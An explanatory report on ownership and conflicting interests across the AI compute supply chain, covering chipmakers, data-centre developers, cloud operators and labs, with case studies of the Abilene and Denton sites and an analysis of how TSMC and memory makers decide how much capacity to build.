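# Conflicting interests among the owners of AI chips, data centres and models

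## Who owns AI computing power and why their interests differ

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Large models run on accelerators (chips built for AI calculations), and a big data centre holds hundreds of thousands of them. Almost no company owns everything it needs. One firm makes the machines that print the chips, others design and manufacture the chips, and the lab (the company that develops the model) usually rents them from another company. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy economies, finds the same features at most layers of this supply chain: few suppliers, high barriers to entry, investment across layers, heavy state intervention, and demand that often exceeds supply.

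A handful of companies own most of the finished chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, while Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. These estimates rest on company disclosures and analysts' guesses, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

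OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it runs on, but it was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### The chain, from lithography to model

The chain starts in the Netherlands, where ASML builds, sells and services the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that ASML made those record sales in the third quarter of 2026 and kept 57.5% of the money after production costs. It spent decades developing the machines, partly in alliance with Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which wanted to buy them. ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces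 expansion plans*, and its customers already forecast that they will want more than it plans to make. These forecasts are not orders, so if the boom fades, customers can lower them, but ASML will still have the factories.

The machines go to foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs and charge for the finished wafers. TSMC of Taiwan leads, with Samsung some way behind. A leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars and can only make chips, so a foundry's greatest fear is a half-empty plant. TSMC is partly protected from a fall in AI demand because it also makes chips for phones, PCs and other products. *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026) estimates that these other chips bring in about two thirds of its revenue. Memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron) supply the fast memory that sits beside each processor. They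 have also invested heavily in plants, and they have a long history of building during a shortage and then selling into a glut.

Chip designers own their chip designs and the accompanying software, but generally no factories. Nvidia is the largest, AMD sells a rival line, and Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs. Nvidia earns a margin on each accelerator and has invested in research, software and advance orders to its suppliers. It is most exposed to its largest customers, because four or five of them supply about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and several of those are designing their own chips. Google has gone furthest, and already gets about three quarters of its compute from TPUs.

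Data-centre developers, such as Crusoe, Vantage and Digital Realty, find land, secure permits and a grid connection, put up the building and collect rent. Because they cannot move a building to a better tenant, they worry about tenants leaving and about power arriving two years late.

Cloud operators fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing power, by the hour or under long contracts with a minimum spend. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held 65% of the general cloud market, according to 2025 figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026). They compete with Oracle and with neoclouds, younger firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out accelerators. The business is profitable but needs a lot of cash. Amazon's cloud arm took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made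 about $18 billion of operating income, yet Amazon as a whole reported free cash flow (what remains after investment) of minus $42.4 billion, according to *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). The risk for a cloud operator is that its chips lose their value before they have earned back their purchase price.

The labs are at the end of the chain. OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest independent ones, while Google and Meta have in-house labs. Labs sell access to models, by subscription or by the amount of text processed. They have spent money on training runs and, increasingly, committed to buying computing capacity. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against revenue that the press put at $16.8 billion. A lab can get into trouble by having too little compute,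 which forces it to turn customers away, or too much, which leaves it owing rent on idle machines.

Companies throughout the chain borrow from banks, bond investors, private credit funds and sometimes their own suppliers. A lender earns no more than the agreed interest, so it cares less about how high AI revenue might climb than about whether the rent keeps coming in, and what used accelerators would sell for if it didn't. So far, financing has not been the tightest limit, and Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that it is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading labs.

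Governments own little of this hardware, but they grant permits, pay some of the subsidies and decide which chips may cross borders. They want tax revenue and strategic advantage. They worry about dependence on foreign suppliers, strained power grids, and models they cannot restrain.

### Owning, operating, using, switching off

A company can "have" a data centre in at least four senses. It may own the chips or the building, operate them (keep them running and hold administrator access), hold a contract to use them, or be able to switch them off. One company can hold all four powers, as Google does at many of its own sites, but they are often split among different parties.

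xAI, a lab that now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to train its own models. In 2026 SpaceX rented the entire site, with computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus lists a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at two clusters, and either side can cancel, so SpaceX can end Anthropic's use of the machines. Other parties may also have a claim on the site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors share in some of xAI's data centres through special-purpose companies, and that a technology firm can own a cluster outright and still have pledged it to a lender.

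Anthropic's plan to escape this dependence divides the powers differently. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic will therefore still rent computing power in what people describe as its own data centres, but from partners that do not sell a competing model.

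Owning shares in an AI company also doesn't necessarily bring control over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, states that the company's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting stock. A single founders' share, with no claim on profits, carries 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate trust can elect most of the board. Amazon's stake, worth about $74 billion on paper in the spring of 2026 according to Fortune (2026), consisted of convertible notes and non-voting shares. Amazon therefore has a strong financial interest in Anthropic's success but very little say in its decisions.

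### Why they need each other, and what they fight over

An AI chip earns nothing without a building, a large supply of power and a model that somebody will pay to use, and a model can't run without chips. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes, for investors, between capacity that a lab has under contract and capacity that already has its power and permits. Because chips, data centres and models are worth more together than apart, their owners make more by cooperating, but they have to agree on how to divide the gain. They have mostly done this through alliances. Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, mapped the relations among 25 leading companies and found that labs and clouds were tied chiefly by strategic partnerships, which he attributed partly to the labs' need to secure compute for large training runs.

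Three ideas from economics explain the division. A control right is the power to decide how an asset is used when no contract specifies it. For example, if the contract does not specify which customer loses capacity during a power cut, the holder of the control right chooses. An outside option is what a party would get from its next-best alternative if it left the deal. A sunk investment is money a party has already spent and cannot recover by leaving.

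Suppose a lab could earn $100 million a year, before rent, from a cloud operator's proposed site. It could make $15 million a year after rent by using slower chips elsewhere, so it would pay at most $85 million a year for the site. The operator would spend $65 million a year, with $50 million going to pay off the building and chips and $15 million to power and staff. Any rent between $65 million and $85 million would leave both better off, with a combined gain of $20 million a year.

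Now suppose the operator builds the site before agreeing on the rent. It owes the $50 million whatever happens. If the next-best tenant would pay only $40 million, the operator is better off accepting anything above that from the lab. The rent could then be anywhere from $40 million to $85 million, and the lab can push it towards the bottom of that range. Economists call this hold-up: extracting better terms from the other side once it has made an investment it can't recover. In a shortage, the operator can push the rent up instead. If another tenant would pay $80 million, the lab has to pay at least that, even though neither the chips nor the lab's business has changed.

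The two sides both want the deal to happen and disagree only about the terms, so their interests are imperfectly aligned rather than opposed. Anthropic, for example, has committed more than $100 billion over a decade to Amazon's chips and cloud. Amazon gains when Anthropic grows, but it would still like the rent to be higher. If Amazon held a tenth of Anthropic (an illustrative figure), an extra $10 million of rent would cost it roughly $1 million through its stake and leave it about $9 million ahead. Interests are opposed when two labs want the same TPU for the same hour. Google can give that hour to its own lab, Google DeepMind, or rent it to Anthropic, but it can't do both.

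### Five conflicts

The most familiar conflict is over price, which determines how the owners split the joint gain. Each owner's share depends mostly on its alternatives to the deal. The price of an hour on a GPU, the most common kind of accelerator, rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Because those two were bidding for everything available, a cloud operator could lose any other customer and still sell its capacity.

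A second conflict, which can persist even after the parties agree on price, is over who bears the risk of a fall in demand. Anthropic has promised at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, much of it payable whether or not it uses the capacity (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of its own customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The cloud companies have therefore shifted much of the risk to Anthropic, which has been less able to shift it to its customers. Williams (2026), who read the whole prospectus for *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. If revenue falls short and Anthropic cannot pay what it owes, its suppliers will lose money too.

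Price does not always determine who gets scarce capacity, because suppliers also ration it by queue, contract or preference. ASML will have to do some rationing if its customers' forecasts for 2027 and 2028 hold. Google rations computing power internally. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as the systems that choose advertisements.

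Scarce computing power is a greater risk to a buyer whose supplier is also a rival. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors, could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn enough about its business to inform their own strategies. Companies use a prospectus to list possible risks, so the warning is not evidence that any of the three has done this, but they do have an incentive to. At the extreme, that incentive leads to foreclosure, which means denying or worsening a rival's access to an input or to customers. SpaceX did the opposite when it leased Colossus to Anthropic, evidently judging the rent to be worth more than the advantage of keeping a competitor short of chips.

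The last conflict is between everyone in the chain and people outside it. If a utility pays for new power lines by raising all its customers' bills, the data centre costs less for the developer, the cloud provider and the lab, so none of them has a reason to object. Neighbours do have a reason, and Morningstar reports that opposition to data centres is growing around the United States and becoming a big election-year issue. AI models can also harm outsiders. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments could use compute to enforce rules against reckless AI development, because chips are physical objects that someone can withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. However, the companies best placed to withhold chips profit from supplying them.

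## Finding out who decides what at a data centre

Control of a data centre is often split between companies, so anyone who wants to rent space there, lend against it or regulate it first has to work out which company to deal with. Headlines are an unreliable guide. People call the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI's data centre, although OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips.

An analyst can start by listing every party with money or equipment in the site: the landowner, the developer, the cloud operator, the user, the chip supplier, the lenders and any outside investors. The grid operator and the permit authorities also belong on the list, because they can stop the site even if they have no money in it. The analyst can then record who can make each of five decisions, who can block it, and who pays if it goes wrong. These decisions are whether to expand, which chips to install,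 which tenant to accept, how to supply power, and when to shut down. It helps to mark the decisions where the party deciding does not bear the cost, because that party has little reason to be careful.

Suppose a developer is running two months late on a building and could catch up by paying $10 million for extra crews. It doesn't, because the delay costs it only $3 million a month in lost rent, or $6 million in total. But the cloud company leasing the building has already bought the chips. Keeping them in a warehouse costs it $20 million a month in interest and lost value, or $17 million after subtracting the rent it isn't yet paying. The two-month delay therefore costs the two companies $40 million together, four times the price of avoiding it. The cloud company could pay for the crews itself, or it could have negotiated a late fee of more than $2 million a month.

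### Who decides at Abilene

Crusoe, the developer, is building the campus on a site run by Lancium, an energy company. According to Data Center Observer, an anonymous online directory, Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure. Oracle owns the Nvidia chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the capital cost of eight buildings at $31.2 billion.

Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, among the project's partners. Oracle leases the site, so its rent should repay the investors and any lenders. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the power comes mainly from the regional grid and that Oracle has described the 350-megawatt gas plant on the site as a backup.

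The leases and loan agreements are private, so some entries in this table are inferences from who owns what.

| Decision | Who can make it | Who can block it | Who pays if it goes wrong | Does the decider pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | Crusoe | A tenant that won't sign, lenders, the landowner, the grid operator | Crusoe and its investors, if the new buildings stand empty | Crusoe does. A tenant that drops out before signing does not |
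| Choose the chips | Oracle, to suit OpenAI's work | Nvidia, by selling its chips elsewhere | Oracle, if the chips lose value too fast; OpenAI, if they are too slow | Partly |
| Choose the tenant | Crusoe, for new buildings | Probably the lenders | Crusoe and the lenders, if the tenant stops paying | Mostly |
| Supply power | The grid operator, and whoever runs the gas plant | Permit authorities | Oracle and OpenAI, whose machines stop | Mostly not |
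| Shut down | Oracle, by cutting off OpenAI; Crusoe or the grid operator, by cutting the power | Perhaps a court, usually afterwards | OpenAI loses computing power, and Oracle may lose revenue | Oracle partly, the others little |

A site can also shut down without anyone deciding that it should. In early 2026, winter weather affected some liquid-cooling machinery at Abilene and took buildings offline for days, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal. Whoever designs and runs the cooling decides how much to spend on protecting it from the cold, but Oracle's chips and OpenAI's work stop if it fails. People familiar with the incident told Bloomberg it had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe, but both companies said their relationship was strong.

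### The expansion that OpenAI did not take

Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had been talking since mid-2025 about expanding the campus from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2. The talks collapsed in March 2026, as Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) first reported. Most later coverage put the abandoned expansion at roughly 600 megawatts.

Bloomberg's sources blamed financing and OpenAI's frequently changing forecasts of how much it would need. Oracle had recently announced plans to raise another $50 billion in debt and equity for data centres, according to Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns*.

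*Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, from Tom's Hardware, explains a different "real reason" reported by The Information, a technology news site. Power for the new buildings was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, called Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware concludes that OpenAI would have been paying for outdated hardware. That doesn't quite follow, because buildings that open in a year can use the chips on sale by then. The argument works better if OpenAI could get the new chips running sooner at another site, which would fit the company's account. Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, wrote that OpenAI had considered expanding Abilene further but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations".

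Crusoe now needed a tenant. According to Bloomberg's sources, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it try to attract Meta, so that the space would be filled with Nvidia's chips rather than those of its rival AMD. Nvidia had some reason to worry, since Meta had agreed the month before to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD equipment. Nvidia did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

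As far as outsiders know, Nvidia had no formal right to choose Crusoe's tenant, but it gained influence over the choice through a deposit and an introduction. The deposit was less than 1% of what it would cost to fill 600 megawatts. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for the existing buildings, about $38 million per megawatt of computing equipment, that would be around $23 billion, much of it for chips. Nvidia also invests directly in several of its customers, whereas this deposit went to the landlord.

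Oracle responded on 9 March by calling the reports "false and incorrect". It said that two buildings were fully operational, that it was working "in lockstep" with Crusoe, and that it had completed the leasing for its wider agreement to develop 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI. The next day it added that the planned capacity at Abilene was not delayed. As Tom's Hardware points out, Oracle did not say whether it had dropped the expansion. The expansion was a separate lease that nobody had signed, so Oracle could have dropped it while the existing campus stayed on schedule. Oracle also had a reason to word its statements carefully, because shareholders were suing it over its disclosures about the build-out.

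Microsoft took the space. On 27 March Crusoe (2026) announced two new buildings for Microsoft next to the existing campus, each designed for 336 megawatts of computing equipment, with a 900-megawatt power plant on the site. Crusoe expects to connect the first building to power in mid-2027. The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*, citing Bloomberg, describes this as the capacity that Oracle and OpenAI had given up. Microsoft, which owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and was once its exclusive cloud provider, will run its own machines next door to OpenAI.

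It is unclear whether Nvidia got anything for its deposit. Crusoe's announcement does not mention the money or name a chip supplier. Meta still became a Crusoe customer in June, signing up for about 1.6 gigawatts at other sites in Texas and Missouri (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*).

OpenAI's change of mind seems to have done little harm to Crusoe, which announced another tenant within three weeks. Crusoe had what the previous section called a good outside option. Developers can't count on having one, even in a shortage. In June 2026 Crusoe said that it had paused a planned data centre in Wyoming after failing to win customers including Google (Collins, 2026, *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*). Google, whose refusal to sign a lease had helped to hold up the project, later bought the site from Crusoe, which had already arranged the approvals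 and a plan for the power.

### When the developer is late

A data centre in Denton, north of Dallas, is owned and leased in the same way as Abilene. Core Scientific, a former cryptocurrency miner, owns the site. The neocloud CoreWeave leases it and installs Nvidia chips, which it rents to OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, heavy rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days, according to Dow Jones' *CoreWeave's Staggering Fall From Market Grace Highlights AI Bubble Fears* (2025). Design changes to some CoreWeave sites caused further delays.

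Buying the developer, Core Scientific, would have given CoreWeave control of the construction schedule. CoreWeave agreed in July to pay $9 billion for the company, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer on 30 October, as reported in Bloomberg's *Core Scientific Investors Spurn CoreWeave Takeover in Vote* (2025).

Eleven days later, CoreWeave told investors that a developer was late in delivering a "powered shell", a finished building with electricity but no computing equipment. CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast to between $5.05 billion and $5.15 billion. The previous quarter's forecast was $5.15 billion to $5.35 billion (Fortune, 2025).

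Its forecast for capital spending fell much further, from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, according to *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* (Wang, 2025). Most of this was not a saving, because CoreWeave counts equipment as capital spending only once it is in service, and until then records it as "construction in progress". That item grew by $2.8 billion in three months, to $6.9 billion, as a direct result of the delay, according to CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Outsiders can therefore see mismatched schedules as a fall in reported capital spending and a rise in the value of equipment waiting for a building.

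The customer agreed to start later and extend the contract's end date to compensate, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value. It still had to wait for the revenue, and its shares fell 16% the next day. OpenAI got its computing power late. iTiger's *US AI Data Center Narrative Shifts*, citing unnamed sources, reports that another customer, Microsoft, had earlier scaled back its contracts with CoreWeave because of delays at Denton.

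CoreWeave's explanation made it hard to judge how widespread the delays were. Michael Intrator, its chief executive, spoke of a problem at "one data center", while his finance chief blamed a single provider, which might be building several sites. Intrator also declined to say whether that provider was Core Scientific. Bisnow's *Data Center Delays Trigger Sell-Off Of AI Cloud Firm CoreWeave* noted at the time that neither the developer nor the customer had been identified, although several analysts had guessed the developer.

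Denton did catch up. It had only a few racks in November but more than 16,000 GPUs by the end of December, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* estimates that about half of the site's 262 megawatts was running by early March 2026, and all of it by July.

### What the public record leaves out

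Public records are best at showing what is being built and how far along it is. An air-permit application for Abilene includes blueprints of the first two buildings, and filings with the Texas licensing department give completion dates for the interior work. Satellite images show cooling equipment, from which Epoch AI estimates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch also checks the car parks, because a building with many cars neatly parked outside is more likely to be operating. It combines these clues with what companies say, such as Oracle's statement in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer.

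Company accounts can also show who is paying for construction. Core Scientific reported in its annual filing for 2025 that it had committed to $989.8 million of capital spending, mostly for converting its data centres, and that it would pass $716.8 million of this on to its customer. That customer was evidently CoreWeave, which was therefore paying for much of the work at sites it did not own. Developers' filings can give early warning of delays too. Core Scientific disclosed changes to its construction schedule in February 2025, nine months before CoreWeave cut its forecasts.

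It is harder to find out who is using the machines. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that satellite and aerial images may not make clear who owns or uses the chips, and Epoch AI still lists OpenAI as the "likely" user at Denton.

Most of the table's uncertain entries depend on contract terms that are usually private, such as whether a lender can veto a tenant, who pays rent during a power cut, what a developer owes for being late, and when either side can terminate. A prospective tenant or lender can ask to read these terms before committing any money. A regulator may need a legal power to demand them, and the neighbours will probably never see them.

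## Deciding how much capacity to build

A supplier has to decide how big a factory or data centre to build years before it knows how much its customers will want. If it builds too little, it misses sales, and if it builds too much, it pays for idle machines. A shortage hurts its customers too, often more than it hurts the supplier, because they may earn most of the profit from each chip. But the supplier usually bears the whole cost of idle capacity, so it builds less than its customers would like.

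### A rule for choosing capacity

Operations researchers call the standard solution the newsvendor rule, because it also tells a newspaper seller how many copies to stock. The supplier should keep adding capacity until the probability that it can meet all the demand reaches

Cu / (Cu + Co)

where Cu is the profit it loses on each unit it is short, and Co is its loss on each idle unit.

Suppose demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 200 units, and the supplier earns 2 on each unit it sells and loses 3 on each idle one. The rule gives 2/(2+3), or 0.4, so the supplier builds 140 units, which is enough to meet demand in 40% of cases. It has no reason to build more, because one more unit would have a 60% chance of selling, worth 1.2 on average, and a 40% chance of standing idle, which would cost 1.2 on average.

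Its customers want it to build more. If they earn 10 from using each unit, the whole chain earns 12. A single company that owned the whole chain would still lose 3 on each idle unit, so it would aim for a 12/(12+3), or 0.8, chance of having enough capacity to meet demand, and build 180 units.

The customers can close the gap by agreeing to pay the supplier 2.5 for every idle unit. The supplier then loses only 0.5 on each, so the rule gives 2/(2+0.5), which is also 0.8, and the supplier builds 180. The table shows what each side would earn on average.

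| Terms | Units built | Supplier's profit | Customers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier bears the whole idle loss | 140 | 240 | 1,320 | 1,560 |
| Same terms, but supplier builds more anyway | 180 | 200 | 1,480 | 1,680 |
| Customers pay 2.5 per idle unit | 180 | 280 | 1,400 | 1,680 |

If customers ask for 180 units without offering the guarantee, the supplier would lose 40 in profit by agreeing. With the guarantee, the supplier gains 40 and the customers gain 80. The customers could offer a higher price instead, but to get 180 units through price alone, they would have to give up their entire profit.

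The rule assumes a fixed price, known odds and capacity that lasts for one selling season. But a chip plant lasts for many years, a glut lowers the price of every chip, and nobody knows the odds. The rule is therefore more useful for predicting which way a change in terms will push a supplier than for calculating how many factories it should have.

### Why TSMC held back

TSMC, the leading foundry, spent $29.8 billion on plants and equipment in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). When an analyst asked about a possible AI bubble, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" too, and that investing so much carelessly would be "a big disaster". He had spent three or four months questioning his customers and the cloud companies that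 buy from them. He asked the cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses and checked their finances. He was satisfied that the demand was real and that the cloud companies were "very rich".

A new plant takes two to three years to build, so Wei expected the 2026 budget to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, with most of the new capacity arriving in 2028 and 2029. By the same reasoning, the 2026 shortage results from decisions TSMC made around 2023 and 2024.

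The analyst Ben Thompson blamed those decisions in *TSMC Risk* (Stratechery, January 2026). He points out that TSMC cut its capital spending in both 2023 and 2024, just as cloud companies were starting to spend heavily on AI after the release of ChatGPT. He argues that TSMC has shifted the risk of misjudging demand to the cloud companies, which lose revenue when they can't get enough chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all told investors that they had more demand than they could serve. Chiam, Xie and Wang add in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $6 billion in February 2026 alone and would have risen more with more compute.

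These statements may overstate the loss. Executives like to tell investors that customers are queueing, and some of those customers will buy later. A shortage of chips wasn't always the obstacle either, since CoreWeave was waiting for a building at Denton.

Thompson himself calls TSMC's caution "extremely rational". Nearly all of a foundry's costs are in its plants, so they hardly fall when orders do, and a glut could lower its prices for years. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives some reason to fear a glut. Matsuoka estimates that the amount of text and other data that AI models process must roughly double every year for four years for the data centres already announced to pay for themselves. He considers those due in 2028 and 2029 the most exposed, and puts the chance of a crash at 25%. That probability is a judgement,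 and he is modelling the owners of accelerators, not foundries. But if those owners stop buying in 2028, TSMC's new plants will open just as demand falls.

TSMC's profits seem to justify building more capacity than the cautious supplier would. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC kept about $68 of every $100 of sales after production costs. If it loses $68 for every $100 of orders it lacks the capacity to fill, and at most the other $32 when that capacity stands idle, the rule gives at least 0.68, compared with the cautious supplier's 0.4.

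However, a shortage probably costs TSMC less than $68, because a customer it turns away has few other places to go and is likely to come back. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* puts TSMC's share of the advanced logic chips in AI servers at more than 90%. A glut would cost TSMC more than $32, because it would also have to accept lower prices on the chips it still sold.

TSMC may also have misjudged demand. Chiam and colleagues say the shortage caught it "flat-footed", whereas Thompson sees a deliberate choice. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a misjudgement from a deliberate choice, because both result in too few plants.

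### What TSMC has done since

In July 2026 TSMC raised its budget for the year to $60–64 billion. Wei gave rising demand as the main reason, but he also said that equipment had become more expensive, so part of the increase won't add capacity (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC also promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion. Wei declined to give a firm schedule, saying it would depend on the market. This limits TSMC's risk, because it can slow down before spending the money.

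By October TSMC had raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44%, from nearly 30% in January, but left its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC is investing much more than before, but on these figures it will spend 34% to 36% of its 2026 revenue on plants and equipment, compared with about 34% in 2025.

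TSMC's budgets will probably grow. Its board approves spending every quarter, often for later years. It approved a record $45.0 billion in February, according to the technology site 3DTested, and $31.3 billion in May, according to TSMC's *Board of Directors' Resolutions* (2026). IntelliNews' *Taiwan’s TSMC greenlights $29.4bn expansion budget* (2026) reports $29.4 billion in August, and 钛媒体's *台积电批准409亿美元资本预算，用于长期产能扩张*, a Chinese news item, reports $40.9 billion in November. The four approvals total about $147 billion, compared with $68 billion in 2025.

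TSMC sounded bolder in October, too. In *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's earnings call, 张 reports Wei as saying that TSMC does not intend to leave business to others. Wei announced another plant in Taiwan for the 3-nanometre process, which most new accelerators use, with production due in the first half of 2028. TSMC had usually stopped adding capacity for a process once it reached its target. Wei also confirmed that TSMC was looking at sites in Texas and was in talks over Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain were struck by how openly TSMC was asserting its bargaining power.

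Thompson had argued that only the fear of losing business to a competitor would make TSMC take on more risk. Terafab, Samsung and Intel may have created that fear, but demand was also rising, so it is hard to say how much the competition mattered.

TSMC still has to work out how much of the demand is real. In July Wei said he believed that every customer was telling him the truth, but that their truths put together were "not a truth". For example, if two chip designers each expect to win 60% of the same market, together they will ask for 120% of the capacity needed to supply it. Customers who don't pay for idle plants also have a reason to ask for plenty of capacity. TSMC therefore checks whether data centres have the buildings and racks to use its chips, and by October it was sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies in the United States.

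It also produces more without the risk of building a new plant, by getting more wafers out of its existing lines and converting equipment from its older 5-nanometre process to the 3-nanometre one. Equipment that can switch between processes is less likely to stand idle, so it is safer to buy.

### The memory shortage

Memory makers face the same decision, but their prices swing much more. DRAM is the working memory in computers and phones, and accelerators use stacks of it called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Matsuoka, who estimates that memory now makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an accelerator's components. New plants won't add much supply until 2027 and 2028, and SK Hynix's leaders have warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

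TSMC has been more restrained about prices. Its finance chief said in January that price rises over the past few years had only covered its rising costs. Wei said in July that he would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because his customers couldn't survive it. The shortage therefore affects TSMC's customers mainly through delays, while memory buyers also pay higher prices.

That makes a shortage very profitable for memory makers, and Wei mentioned one company's 86% gross margin. If that margin lasted, a memory maker following the rule would build enough to meet demand in about 86% of cases. But a plant started now will earn the margin of 2028 or later, when rivals' new plants will also be pushing prices down. Matsuoka considers two possibilities, that memory prices return to normal from 2028 or that they stay high until 2030. A company has to commit to a new plant before it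 knows which it will face.

Until those plants open, memory makers mainly have to decide what to produce on their existing lines. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that this will rise to nearly four times with the next generation. HBM used to earn enough extra profit to make up for this, but by March 2026 margins on ordinary DRAM had come close to those on existing HBM contracts, or even passed them. Accelerator makers will probably have to pay more for HBM in the next round of contracts if they want memory makers to produce more of it.

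Weak sales of phones and PCs could free some capacity. A 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would release ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026's demand for HBM, according to Chiam and colleagues. But HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity, so the same wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expect shipments to fall by 10% to 15%, and they think Samsung has already planned for this.

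### Getting a supplier to build more

Customers can pay in advance, promise to buy, or help a second foundry compete. None of these will ease the shortage much before 2028, because TSMC and the memory makers are also short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house their equipment. A buyer who pays a deposit in late 2026 for chips in 2027 is mostly paying to be served before other customers.

A prepayment helps most when the supplier is short of cash or afraid of being left with idle capacity. TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, so it doesn't need the loan that a refundable prepayment would provide. It would have more reason to build if it could keep the prepayment when a customer failed to take the chips. In the earlier example, a deposit of 2.5 per unit on those terms has the same effect as the guarantee. The customer's main cost is tying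 up the money. At 10% interest, paying $1 billion two years early costs it $210 million. Nvidia has used prepaid supply agreements since the chip shortage of 2021.

A long-term purchase commitment requires no cash up front, but the supplier has to trust that the customer will be able to pay. Plants are most likely to stand idle in a slump, which is also when customers are most likely to run out of money. Suppose the supplier in the example thinks there is only a 60% chance that it will collect the promised 2.5. The promise is then worth 1.5, and the supplier builds 157 units instead of 180. Wei therefore had good reason to check how rich the cloud companies were.

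GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, signed long-term agreements during the 2021 shortage. When demand fell in 2023, it collected payments from some customers that bought less than they had promised. The labs' take-or-pay contracts, which guarantee cloud companies a minimum payment, protect TSMC only indirectly. Chiam and colleagues say the labs' commitments give TSMC a view of demand several years ahead, but if a lab leaves its capacity unused, the payment goes to the cloud company. TSMC's finance chief said in January that it was carrying "a greater burden of CapEx investment for our customers", which suggests it still bears much of the risk.

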